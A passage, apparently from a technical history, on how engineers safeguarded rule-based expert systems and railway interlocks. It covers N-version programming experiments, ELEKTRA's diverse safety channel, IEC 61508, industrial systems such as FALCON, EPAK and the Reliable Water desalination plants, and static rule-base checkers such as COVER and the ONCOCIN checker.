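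The interlocking at Rome's Termini station combines triplication and diversity in one mechanism. Its three computers vote, and according to Powell and colleagues, each runs different application software, written by separate teams in different languages. The vote can therefore mask a design fault in one program as well as the failure of one computer. All three programs perform the same task, whereas ELEKTRA's safety channel only checks the logic channel's proposals.

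### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Diversity makes the system much safer if the faults in the two programs are independent. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, both would fail together by chance on only one in a million. These joint failures are the dangerous ones when the two channels stop if they disagree. A joint failure is a common-mode failure if both programs made the same mistake for the same reason.

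In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides between the results. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of one program, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen. All were graduate students or seniors with good grades. The task came from an aerospace company, and the program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

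The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received fifteen sets of test data with the right answers. Every finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults in all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate program that had been through several million tests. They counted a case as a failure if any of the program's 241 results was wrong.

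Six of the individual programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, and eight failed in two of those. Given the published failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases with more than one failure, roughly a tenth as many. The excess was far larger for some pairs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times. They failed together in 325 cases, when about two would be expected by chance.

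The shared mistakes came from the parts of the problem that people found hard. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Even the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the shared mistakes.

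Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had followed no proper development method and had tested too little. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also cite a later NASA-led study, with 20 programs and 921,000 test cases, that used a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent. The critics had cited a UCLA experiment with few identical faults, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested it for independence. They add that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that failures are independent.

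This reply seems convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. A second program can still be useful. In their data, an average program failed about 700 times per million cases, while an average pair failed together about 13 times, where independence would predict less than one. A pair that stopped on disagreement would therefore have let through far fewer errors than a single program, but far more than independence would predict. The true figure may be a little lower than 13, since two programs that fail together can still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. Powell and colleagues also note that a later analysis of the same data found a substantial gain in reliability from using several versions.

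An engineer can't simply apply this figure to a railway, because the programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and the rate of joint failure depends on the problem. Measuring that rate for the railway's own software is harder still. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million cases corresponded to about twenty years of use, if an unusual event occurred every ten minutes, but a signalling system must fail dangerously far less often than once in twenty years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to take their place.

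N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun to produce many versions from one specification. They still need to find out which mistakes those versions share.

### How a checker differs, and what it still shares

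All 27 students in the experiment had to solve the same problem, so they met the same difficulties, but ELEKTRA's safety channel has a different task from its logic channel. It only has to recognise a dangerous route, which is usually easier than finding a route. Because it doesn't search for routes, it cannot repeat the logic channel's search mistakes. In the evening example, the logic channel made a mistake in tracking a sequence of commands. The safety rules read the detector directly, so they didn't need to track the sequence.

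That is a good reason to expect fewer shared faults, though some could remain. Powell and colleagues discuss a related design, the recovery block, in which a backup program takes over if the first program's result fails an acceptance test. They list related faults between a program and its acceptance test among the main causes of failure. A checker and the program it checks still share some work. For instance, both of ELEKTRA's channels have to decide whether a section of track is empty, and two programmers could misread an unusual sequence of detector reports in the same way.

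The two channels can also receive the same wrong information. If rust on the rails keeps a track circuit from detecting a train, and both channels rely on that circuit, both will treat the track as empty. Using two different programs or three computers does not protect against this.

A wrong specification is the hardest case. Suppose the plan of the invented station puts the boundary of the platform 1 section too close to points 5. The detectors could then show a long train entirely within the section while its last wagon hung over the route to platform 2. The logic channel would propose clearing signal A, and the safety channel's checks would all pass. Both programs would be working as specified, and the incoming train would hit the wagon. Knight and Leveson's experiment provides little evidence about this danger because they had prepared their specification with great care and blamed none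 of the shared faults on it, whereas every site needs a new station plan.

Having different people write the two channels would help only if they also worked out the safety conditions separately, and perhaps surveyed the site separately too. Even then, both groups would probably start from the same railway rulebook. Knight and Leveson cite a report by Taylor that about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe contained common faults.

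### What the record in service shows

Alcatel Austria put the first ELEKTRA into operation in 1989. Kantz and Koza report that about 15 were in service by 1995 and more were on the way. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) describes a much larger one that controlled 188 points at the marshalling yard in Wels, between Salzburg and Linz. Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria. Thales, a later supplier of the system, lists further installations in Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland.

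The railway kept buying ELEKTRA, which suggests that it worked well enough in daily use, but sales figures don't measure safety. Kantz and Koza say in their abstract that they discuss experience with the fault-tolerance mechanisms, and they give dates and the number of sites. The abstract doesn't include how many commands the safety channel blocked, how many of those blocks were needless, or how many unsafe commands both channels let through. Without these counts, nobody can tell how much the safety channel added. If it never blocked a command, the logic channel might have made no errors, or the safety channel might have missed them.

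The small number of sites also limits what even a perfect safety record could prove. Thales claims SIL 4 for ELEKTRA, the highest of four safety integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines that level for a function in continuous use as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Even if all 15 systems had been running since the start of 1989, they would have accumulated fewer than a million hours by the middle of 1995. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on the design, the development process and the supporting analysis. It also covers the product as a whole, so it does not show how much the rules contribute to safety.

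### The safety bag in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 extended the idea beyond the railways. One part is a catalogue of techniques. India adopted the 2000 version of this part as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). Several entries resemble mechanisms in the water tank and ELEKTRA: majority voters, watchdogs with their own clock, and circuits that go to the safe state when the power fails. The annexes are informative, so they explain techniques but don't by themselves require anyone to use them.

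The standard also included the safety bag, which its later edition calls a "diverse monitor". The newer name describes the principle better, because the monitor must differ from the program it checks but need not be an expert system. Engineers later built such monitors around learned controllers.

The same standard is much less favourable to another use of artificial intelligence, termed fault correction, in which a program works out how to respond to a fault while the equipment is running instead of following a response that engineers chose in advance. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level. That rating is not a ban, but a developer who uses the technique anyway has to justify it to the assessor.

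Analog Devices describes the restriction as applying to AI in general, which would include ELEKTRA's safety channel, since its designers presented it as artificial intelligence in the title of their first paper. The narrower wording about fault correction avoids this contradiction. A safety bag for a railway signal has to recognise a forbidden state and hold the signal at stop, a response that engineers chose and tested beforehand. A program that corrects faults might reroute the train over other points, and a mistake in choosing the route could create a new danger.

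## 1986 to 1995: expert systems above the controllers of industrial plants

ELEKTRA's rules could block a command but not issue one. In chemical plants and paper mills of the same period, engineers used rules to decide the plant's target temperature, flow or mixture, and usually left conventional equipment to carry out the decision.

The fullest account is Stanley's *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems* (1991), which surveys more than a dozen such systems. Stanley worked for Gensym, which sold G2, the software most of them ran on. He therefore had reason to emphasize successes, and the main failure he reports, DuPont's FALCON, was written without G2. Accounts from DuPont, Chevron and a newspaper confirm parts of his survey and complicate others.

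### Targets, controllers and trips

In a hypothetical plant, a chemical reactor normally runs at 150 degrees Celsius. Every few minutes, the expert system sets a target temperature based on the raw materials and the quality of the product. A conventional controller reads the temperature every second and adjusts a steam valve to hold the target. The controller accepts only targets between 140 and 160 degrees. A trip sits below both systems. It is a hard-wired or separately programmed device with its own sensor, and it shuts off the steam at 175 degrees whatever the controller is doing.

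| Fault | What the controller does | What the trip does |
|---|---|---|
| A rule sets the target to 510 instead of 150 | Rejects the target | Nothing; the temperature stays normal |
| The expert system stops | Holds the last target | Nothing, unless the temperature reaches 175 |
| The controller's own sensor sticks at 145 | Keeps adding steam | Shuts off the steam at 175 |
| A rule sets the target to 158 for a batch that spoils above 152 | Holds 158 accurately | Nothing |

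The last fault gets past both layers because the target is inside the permitted range. Narrowing the range to 148 to 152 degrees would catch it, but would also block targets that other batches need. Setting a separate limit for each target also misses unsafe combinations. A target of 158 degrees may be safe at a low feed rate, but at a high feed rate the reaction may produce more heat than the cooling system can remove, even though both targets are within their limits. The trip would act eventually, but by then the reaction might be heating itself, and shutting off the steam would not stop it.

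Stanley found a conventional control system at the lowest level of almost every application. He explains that most plants already had one, that it handled the simple tasks adequately, and that it ran on more reliable hardware than most computers. This arrangement also protects against some bad rules, although he does not give that as a reason for it.

Separating the rules from the controller also protects against slow rules. *An Architecture for Expert System Based Feedback Control* (Årzén, 1988) describes a laboratory system at Lund in which the rules and the control calculations ran as separate programs, and the control calculations had priority. In the first prototype, the controller worked on a one-second cycle and the rules took two or three seconds to answer a message, but the valve never had to wait for a rule. Both programs ran on the same computer, however, so a hardware failure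 could have stopped both.

In 1987, DuPont applied for a patent on a layered design, *Process control system with reconfigurable expert rules and control modules* (available on Google Patents). The patent recommends running the supervisory program on a separate computer and letting it change the controllers' settings only in steps large enough to matter. Operators get a message giving the time, amount, place and reason for every change, and another whenever a limit prevents one. They can judge from a short list of significant changes whether the rules are working, whereas constant small adjustments would be very hard to follow. The drawback is that small errors go uncorrected. These limits apply to the size of a change, unlike the table in YES/MVS, which certified commands by name.

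Some designs also let the expert system disable controllers in the layer below it. Ordinary controllers are designed on the assumption that their sensors work, so Stanley (1992), in *Expert Systems in the Process Industries*, recommends that diagnostic rules detect a failed sensor and then disable the normal controls that depend on it. That would stop the runaway steam valve in the table before the trip had to act, but a false diagnosis would disable a controller that was working properly. Verbruggen and Åström (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence and Feedback Control*, suggest keeping a simple controller in reserve for one that retunes itself as it runs, which at least gives the plant a fallback. The rules should have no way to disable the trip, even if they can disable controllers.

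### FALCON: diagnosis without control

FALCON was DuPont's first online expert system. It diagnosed faults at a nylon plant in Victoria, Texas, and reported them to the operators, who decided what to do. It had about 650 rules and 31 input variables. Its developers built a detailed simulator of the plant and used it to check that the rules could detect at least 25 likely faults, including failed pumps, fouled heat exchangers and broken control equipment.

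A strange reading can come from a fault in the plant or in the sensor. FALCON separated the two partly by checking whether measurements were consistent with each other, a technique called sensor validation. For example, suppose liquid flows steadily through two vessels in a row, with flowmeters before, between and after them. If the meters read 100, 108 and 100, neither vessel's inflow matches its outflow, and the simplest explanation is that the middle meter reads too high. If they read 108, 100 and 100, only the first vessel is out of balance. Either it is leaking or the first meter reads too high, and the rules can't distinguish these without another measurement.

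The method can detect faults that nobody anticipated. A broken pipe upsets the balance even if no rule mentions broken pipes, so the program can at least warn the operators that something is wrong. This partly solves the problem in the tank example, where the inlet stayed open because the rules didn't cover the sensor's unfamiliar message. However, two faults can hide each other. If the true flow into the first vessel is 100, but the first meter reads 8 too low and the vessel leaks 8, then all three meters read 92 and both balances look correct. FALCON successfully diagnosed only single failures.

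In its first months at the plant, FALCON detected five of six real faults, counting only the types of fault it covered. This was promising, but with so few cases, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent.

### What it costs to silence false alarms

FALCON at first also reported faults that did not exist, because of noise, sensor errors and temporary disturbances in the process. Stanley does not say how many false alarms there were, although that number would matter as much as the five successes.

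A false announcement does no direct harm when the program cannot act, but it leads operators to ignore later ones. Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, describe this problem at a Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, where staff missed alarms among the nuisance ones. According to exida's *Solvay plant Reduces Downtime and Improves Safety through Alarm Management*, old alarms often filled three or four pages of the operators' display, and the alarm horn was off because it would have sounded so often. These alarms came from an ordinary alarm system, but an expert system that makes many false announcements can lead operators to respond the same way.

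DuPont's engineers filtered the sensor readings and made FALCON detect a fault repeatedly before announcing it. Both remedies delayed the announcement. Suppose a reading arrives every 10 seconds, the filter moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading, and the program treats a change of 5 units as a fault. A single false reading 30 units too high moves the filtered value by only 3, so it doesn't trigger an announcement. But if the true value jumps by 10 units and stays there, the filtered value takes seven readings to pass the threshold, since 10 × (1 − 0.9⁷) is about 5.2. If the program must also detect the fault on three consecutive readings, it announces the fault on the ninth, about a minute and a half after the jump.

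Whether a 90-second delay is too long depends on the fault. In one of Stanley's examples, a stuck valve takes half an hour to spoil the product, so the delay hardly matters. The water tank, however, would have overflowed in 40 seconds. FALCON used both raw and filtered readings, which may have reduced the delay, but its developers still had to judge which settings would suppress false announcements and leave the operators enough time to prevent a dangerous condition.

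The plant's thermocouples, which measure temperature, gradually became inaccurate and upset the calculations that compared the heat entering and leaving the equipment. To correct for this drift, the engineers had the program periodically measure the usual size of the imbalance and subtract it. But a real fault, such as fouling in a heat exchanger, can develop just as slowly, and a correction that keeps adapting could remove part of the evidence of it.

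FALCON also had to recognise when the plant's own safety interlocks had acted. After an interlock stops the pumps and closes the valves, rules written for a running plant treat many readings as failures. The operators would then get false diagnoses during a real emergency. Stanley reports that it took considerable effort to make FALCON recognise this state, or an ordinary shutdown, and suppress the misleading advice. The interlocks were unaffected, but the operators got less help. If the program mistook a running plant for a stopped one, it would also suppress diagnoses of real faults until somebody noticed.

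Startup was difficult for a similar reason, because normal readings change quickly during it. A later program avoided the problem by diagnosing nothing until startup was over. Lenz, Fickelscherer and Chester describe it in *Solutions for Information Overload from Process Control Systems* (2004). Their company sold the program to the chemical manufacturer FMC, where it diagnosed faults while a separate Honeywell system ran the plant. Chester had been a principal investigator on FALCON.

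Monsanto had the same trouble with noise at its Krummrich chemical plant, where a G2 system checked 200 of 475 sensors and 100 of 135 control loops. This system too delayed announcements until it had reached the same conclusion several times. Monsanto had found that major disturbances often began with small problems, such as a stuck valve, that set off no alarm and that operators had overlooked. The company estimated that the system saved half of the $500,000 that interruptions cost it each year. That estimate does not show how many faults the system missed or how many false alarms it raised.

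### Why DuPont gave FALCON up

FALCON worked well enough to encourage DuPont to build more expert systems, but the company did not keep it. The developers had written it from scratch in LISP, a programming language popular in AI research, and Stanley says that it cost too much to develop and maintain. DuPont's patent supports his account. It describes FALCON as a joint demonstration project with Foxboro and the University of Delaware that took several years of work, and says the rules were difficult to maintain as the process changed. Both documents promote a replacement, but in the patent DuPont was criticising its own project.

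Maintaining the rules affects safety because plants change constantly. Suppose engineers add a side pipe that takes 8 units of liquid from the first of the two vessels in the earlier example. The meters now read 100, 92 and 92, and an outdated rule triggers a false leak alarm every day. If the staff can't easily correct the rule, they will probably learn to ignore it, and then a real leak will go unnoticed. An outdated rule that controls a valve would be worse, because the valve would move without anyone checking first.

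Stanley argues that the people who run a plant must be able to change its rules themselves. G2 made this easier by letting them work with diagrams of the equipment. DuPont's operators could also record why they had rejected a piece of advice, and an engineer reviewed their comments and updated the rules. This is a sensible way to find outdated rules, but when rules are easy to edit, a hurried correction can introduce a new fault, so each change needs a test.

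Cost was a problem outside DuPont too. Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues, in a 1990 paper about a Chevron refinery, explain that each check in a real-time diagnostic system is simple, but that having so many checks and keeping them correct makes such projects large and expensive. Chevron was trying a smaller program, which classified a few measurements as high, low or OK and looked for stored advice that matched the combination. If it found none, it reported that, and the operator could add advice for the next time. Because the program gave advice only on request, it was unlikely to become a nuisance, but it could not warn an operator who didn't suspect a problem.

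### EPAK: approval after a simulated result

EPAK, which ran on G2 at Norway's largest paper mill, went beyond diagnosis and recommended changes to the paper machine's settings, which an operator had to approve. Before deciding, the operator could see a simulation of how the changes would affect the paper and try out alternatives.

The rules first classified each quality of the paper as high, low or OK. They then chose one to three settings to change, balancing the changes so that correcting one quality would not spoil another. The simulation used a table, the Quality Matrix, which gave the effect of each setting on each quality for a particular grade of paper. The model was linear, so doubling a change doubled its effect, and it allowed for the delay before a change showed.

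Two invented dyes illustrate the calculation. One unit of dye A makes the paper 2 points darker and 1 point redder, while one unit of dye B makes it 1 point less red. To darken the paper by 4 points without changing its redness, the program recommends 2 units of A and 2 of B. If dye B actually removes only half a point of redness per unit on this grade of paper, the paper will come out 1 point too red, even though the simulation predicts no change in redness.

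The prediction looks perfect because the recommendation and the simulation rely on the same mistaken number. In EPAK, the knowledge used to choose a correction was the inverse of the knowledge used to predict its effect, so an error common to both would not show up as a disagreement. An experienced operator might still notice it, but EPAK also had a better safeguard: making a small change first and seeing what happened. With 1 unit of each dye, the paper turns half a point too red, and the operator can stop before making the full change. This works when a small mistake does little harm and its effect appears soon. It would be a poor way to discover that a reactor's target was too high if the test could set off a runaway reaction.

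Stanley reports that operators liked the predictions and that the mill made better decisions faster. He also says that operators of many such systems routinely approved the recommendations, and he describes the human as "a random deadtime in the loop". In control engineering, deadtime is the delay before an action has any effect. On this view, the operator adds little but delay, so letting the system act alone is a natural next step. Stanley thought this might happen with EPAK.

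Reasoning from a high approval rate is weak without a record of what operators refused. Operators may approve nearly everything because the advice is good, because they have stopped checking it, or because they reject only the rare recommendation that would do serious damage. In the last case, they would be a valuable safeguard even if they approved 99 percent of recommendations. In *The Use of Expert Systems for Control System Design*, a position paper written at General Electric, Taylor warns against underestimating what a person does in a seemingly routine job.

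### Reliable Water: no manual controls

Other companies had already let expert systems adjust a process without approval. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first rule-based expert system for controlling kilns to 1982. *Fielded Applications of the LINKman expert control system* (Taunton, Potts and Haspel, 1990) describes a commercial system that ran difficult processes in closed loop, and *ABB‐LINKman Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert* (Haspel, 1992) counts 42 plants that used it. Both accounts come from LINKman's developers, but they show that closed-loop control did not depend on G2. LINKman was a supervisory system, whereas the Reliable Water Company of Massachusetts gave its expert system direct control of the whole plant.

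The company built plants that turned seawater into drinking water in places where no operator or technician was routinely available. The plants had no manual valves or independent gauges. Every sensor fed the computer, and the computer controlled every valve, pump and circuit breaker. A typical system had about 50 inputs, 50 outputs, 700 rules and 470 procedures. The rules formed a hierarchy under the goal "make drinking water", with explicit rules for considering the effects of an action and preventing damage.

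Since nobody was there to restart the plant, much of the program dealt with recovery. Stanley describes what happened after lightning interrupted the power:

1. The expert system shut the plant down in the proper order.
2. It found the circuit breaker that had tripped and physically reset it.
3. It checked all the equipment.
4. It restarted the plant.

The second step deserves caution. A circuit breaker is an interlock that cuts the power when the current is too high, and it works without a computer. Resetting it is usually right after a lightning strike, but if a short circuit in a pump motor tripped it, a reset sends current into the damaged motor again. Some equipment can be checked only with the power on, so the order of the steps is not necessarily wrong, but a cautious designer would have the system try perhaps one reset and then call a person. Stanley mentions no such limit. The breakers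 are also the only independent protective devices he describes in the plant, and the expert system could turn them back on after they tripped.

The system replaced broken equipment with a spare where it could, and otherwise ran the plant at reduced capacity. It regularly calibrated its sensors and checked them against each other. If a sensor failed, it substituted a calculated value. For instance, if 100 units of seawater enter and 35 units of fresh water leave, the other 65 must leave as brine, so the plant can keep running without its brine flowmeter.

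Substituting a calculated value keeps the water flowing but removes a check on the meters. With three working meters, the program can compare what enters with what leaves. Once it calculates one flow from the other two, the figures always agree. If the freshwater meter drifts from 35 to 38, the calculated brine flow falls to 62 and the totals still match. The substitution would be most dangerous for the drinking water's saltiness, because a value calculated from the filtering membrane's normal performance would still look acceptable after the membrane had torn. A safe design would limit how long the plant could run on calculated values and would refuse to use them for the measurements that protect the people drinking the water.

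Stanley writes that operators could always override an expert system, even in closed loop. This is hard to reconcile with a desalination plant that had no manual controls. An operator's instruction would have to pass through the same computer that the operator wanted to overrule, and the only alternative would be to cut the power. That is a crude override, but a shutdown may well be an acceptable fail-safe state for a desalination plant, since a storage tank can supply water for a while.

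*Computers Help Make Salt Water Into Fresh*, an independent 1989 report in The Christian Science Monitor, confirms that a plant in the Canary Islands had no manual valves, gauges or controls. It also mentions one man on site and an alarm to call an operator for major adjustments, so the plant was not entirely unattended. A consultant who worked with water systems in the Caribbean told the newspaper that humidity and frequent power cuts made computers hard to keep running there. Others pointed out that software repairs would require the company's own specialists, who might be far away.

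Stanley says that the plants ran successfully throughout the world, but he gives no figures for breakdowns, failed restarts or water that was too salty. Without these figures, it is difficult to tell whether the 700 rules made up for the missing layer. A later user of G2, the Dutch drinking-water company PWN, kept that layer. According to WaterWorld's *Rule engine increases water treatment capacity by 10 percent* (2006), PWN combined G2's rules with a Siemens control system and still greatly reduced its control operations staff.

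## The 1980s and 1990s: testing a rule base before it is given authority

Klein tested JESQ by sabotaging a working mainframe, and DuPont's engineers ran FALCON against a simulator of the plant. Tests like these exercise only the rules they trigger. Because if-then rules have a regular form, a program can also compare them with each other without running them. Developers call this static checking. They can start it when the rule base is half written, and it covers the rules for rare emergencies as thoroughly as those that fire every day.

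### Anomalies in the rules

A static checker looks for anomalies, which are patterns in the rules that often indicate a mistake. The water tank can illustrate each standard anomaly.

| Anomaly | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: both rules can match at once, with incompatible results | IF "batch ordered", THEN open the inlet | IF "level high", THEN close the inlet |
| Redundancy: both rules match in the same situation, with the same result | IF "batch ordered", THEN open the inlet | IF "batch ordered", THEN open the inlet |
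| Subsumption: the results are the same, but one rule has an extra condition | IF "level high", THEN close the inlet | IF "level high" AND "pump running", THEN close the inlet |
| Circular chain: each rule's conclusion triggers the other | IF "inlet open", THEN record "tank filling" | IF "tank filling", THEN record "inlet open" |
| Gap: a possible input matches no rule, here "sensor fault" | IF "level low", THEN open the inlet | IF "level high", THEN close the inlet |

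This same contradiction caused the floor to flood when two messages arrived in the wrong order. A checker would report it whichever message came first, because it tests only whether some situation can match both rules.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, point out that contradiction is certain to be an error, but redundancy and subsumption may be harmless. Two copies of the batch rule do no damage at first, but if an engineer adds "AND the level is below 90 percent" to one copy and overlooks the other, the second will still open the inlet of a full tank. In a system that adds up evidence for a conclusion, a duplicate rule also counts the same evidence twice.

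The circular pair of rules can keep a false fact in working memory. If the valve shuts and the program deletes "inlet open", the second rule adds it back because "tank filling" is still there.

### Finding a gap with a table

A checker finds gaps by listing every combination of conditions and looking for those that no rule covers. Suppose the tank has only two rules, Cutoff and Batch, and both test current conditions instead of waiting for messages.

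| Level above 90 percent? | Batch ordered? | Rules that match | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cutoff, Batch | Contradiction |
| Yes | No | Cutoff | Inlet closes |
| No | Yes | Batch | Inlet opens |
| No | No | None | Gap |

In the last row, the inlet stays as the previous command left it. That may be acceptable, since Cutoff will close the inlet at 90 percent, or it may waste water. The table doesn't show which, so someone who knows the tank has to decide.

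Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so n conditions give 2ⁿ rows. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows, 20 give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. A computer can search a million rows, but no expert can review thousands of reported gaps.

### The ONCOCIN rule checker

Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, which advised physicians at Stanford's Oncology Day Care Center on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments. Like MYCIN, ONCOCIN only gave advice, but a bad rule could still make it suggest the wrong dose of a toxic drug. An earlier Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, helped experts trace MYCIN's wrong conclusions back to the rules responsible. TEIRESIAS needed a working system and a case that had gone wrong, but ONCOCIN's developers wanted to check rules before they had either.

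Their program kept the tables small by sorting the rules into sets that each determined one value, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each set, it built a table of every combination of the conditions in the rules and marked the problem rows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions in a single table give over a million rows, but if they fall into five sets of four, the five tables have 80 rows in all.

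Suwa and colleagues print the result for seven rules that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The rules used three conditions, which gave eight combinations.

| Blood counts allow a full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | No problem in any of the four combinations |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two redundant rules |
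| No | Yes | No | No rule |
| No | No | Yes | Two contradictory rules |
| No | No | No | No rule |

All four combinations for patients whose blood counts were too low for a full dose had a problem. The other four had none, partly because a default rule, which ONCOCIN tried only when the ordinary rules had failed, covered any patient with adequate counts. In the contradictory row, one rule reduced the dose because of the low counts and the other didn't. ONCOCIN stopped trying rules once one had set the value, so the recommended dose would have depended on which rule came first.

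A default can also hide a gap. In another of the printed tables, for low white blood cell counts, one rule cuts a drug to 25 percent of its dose for counts from 1,500 to just under 2,000, a second cuts it to 50 percent for the next range up, and the default is 100 percent. Going by that table alone, a patient with a count below 1,500 would get the full dose by default, yet the checker reported no problems. ONCOCIN may well have had other rules that postponed treatment for such patients, but this check did not depend on them.

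The checker found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. The contradictions and redundancies usually came from a rule filed under the wrong drug or treatment. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense, and the team realised that several of its yes-or-no conditions were different values of one condition. Correcting that also shrinks the table, because four conditions need only 4 rows instead of 16 if exactly one of them can hold at a time.

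Because the program sorts the rules, it never compares rules that set different values. It could not have found two commands that are each acceptable alone but harmful together, such as a high target temperature and a high feed rate in the chemical reactor.

### CHECK and COVER

*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program that Nguyen and colleagues built at Lockheed for the company's own expert-system framework. CHECK covered all five anomalies in the tank table and added two, unreachable clauses and dead-end clauses. An unreachable clause is a conclusion that no other rule and no goal of the system uses. A dead-end clause is a condition that no rule or outside input can satisfy.

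Dead ends are harder to notice in safety rules than in ordinary control rules. If a programmer types "level hihg" in Cutoff, the rule will never fire, and nobody will notice until the tank is full. The same mistake in an ordinary control rule would probably show up within a day, because the plant would visibly fail to do something. CHECK also charted which rules depended on which others, so an engineer could see what else might be affected before changing a rule.

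A checker that compares rules only in pairs can miss a contradiction that arises through a chain of rules. Suppose one rule concludes "production running" from "batch ordered", and a second opens the inlet whenever production is running. Neither has the same conditions as Cutoff, but a batch order on a full tank leads to both "open" and "close". COVER, a tool that Preece and Shinghal developed at Concordia University in Canada, looked for such conflicts by searching for valid inputs from which the rules could derive incompatible results.

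Preece and Shinghal applied COVER to four systems that other organisations had built for real use. Preece reports in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in each. In DISPLAN, a UK Health Service system for planning health care, with 405 rules and other objects, COVER reported 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 circular chains. These are anomalies, which are not always errors, so the number of real errors among the 66 could be much smaller.

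### Seventy-seven planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults DISPLAN contained, so nobody can tell what share of them COVER found. Rushby and Crow, at SRI International, a research institute in California, had the same difficulty when they compared manual tests with a simple checker on a 100-rule system for NASA's manned maneuvering unit, a jet-powered backpack for astronauts. They found real faults but had no full list to measure against. Other researchers planted faults and counted how many each method found.

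In the first such comparison, static checking found fewer faults than testing. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. Preece reports that their checker found 38 percent of the faults introduced in the specification, 27 percent in the design and 19 percent in the final program. Tests based on what the system was supposed to do found 75, 92 and 62 percent. However, the system was small enough to test exhaustively and the checker could only compare pairs of rules, so the result favours testing more than it would for a large rule base.

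Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), used a larger system and better tools. GIBUS had 207 rules and advised operators on the batteries of satellites in low orbit. A badly over-discharged battery can produce hydrogen, which in extreme cases might destroy the satellite. Different people with experience of debugging such systems prepared three sets of plausible faults, 77 in total, deliberately ignoring what the tools could detect. The researchers then used three tools independently. One checked for inconsistent and redundant rules, another checked for gaps, and the third generated test cases, which the researchers ran.

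| Planted fault | Number | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Tests | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong value, other than a number | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other kinds | 21 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
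| **All** | **77** | **30** | **26** | **25** | **55** |

Each tool found about a third of the faults, and together they found 71 percent. Thirty-one of the 55 faults were each found by only one tool. Leaving out the completeness checker would have missed 13 of these, leaving out the tests 10, and leaving out the consistency checker 8. This is the best evidence from the period for using static checks as well as tests.

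Static checking also took less time. For each faulty version, people spent about two hours on the consistency checker's reports, four hours on the completeness checker's and two days on the test results. A consistency report identifies the faulty rule, while a failed test shows only a wrong answer, which may result from a mistake many rules earlier. These times exclude the help a normal project would need from experts to explain what counts as consistent and to work out the right answer to each test.

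The most worrying result is that the tests missed nine out of ten wrong numbers, which the static tools weren't designed to find. Suppose someone types 95 percent instead of 90 as the level at which Cutoff closes the inlet. Tests at 50 and 97 percent give the right answer with either number, and only a level between 90 and 95 exposes the mistake. The test generator had an option for limit values, but it picked values at random and did not deliberately try those near each threshold. Its largest test set, which had 38 cases, was also designed to fire only 46 percent of the rules.

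More test cases did not always reveal more faults, either. In one faulty version, the 38 cases revealed fewer faults than a set of 29 that was supposed to fire fewer rules, and Preece and colleagues could not explain why.

Their method also made some of the work easier than it would be in practice. They had kept the original GIBUS and dismissed any anomaly already present in it. A developer with an unfinished system has no clean copy and must investigate every report, so the study provides little evidence about the burden of false alarms. The original also supplied the expected test results, which made even tiny numerical errors detectable, but the tests still missed nine of the ten wrong numbers.

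### The nuclear regulator's guidelines

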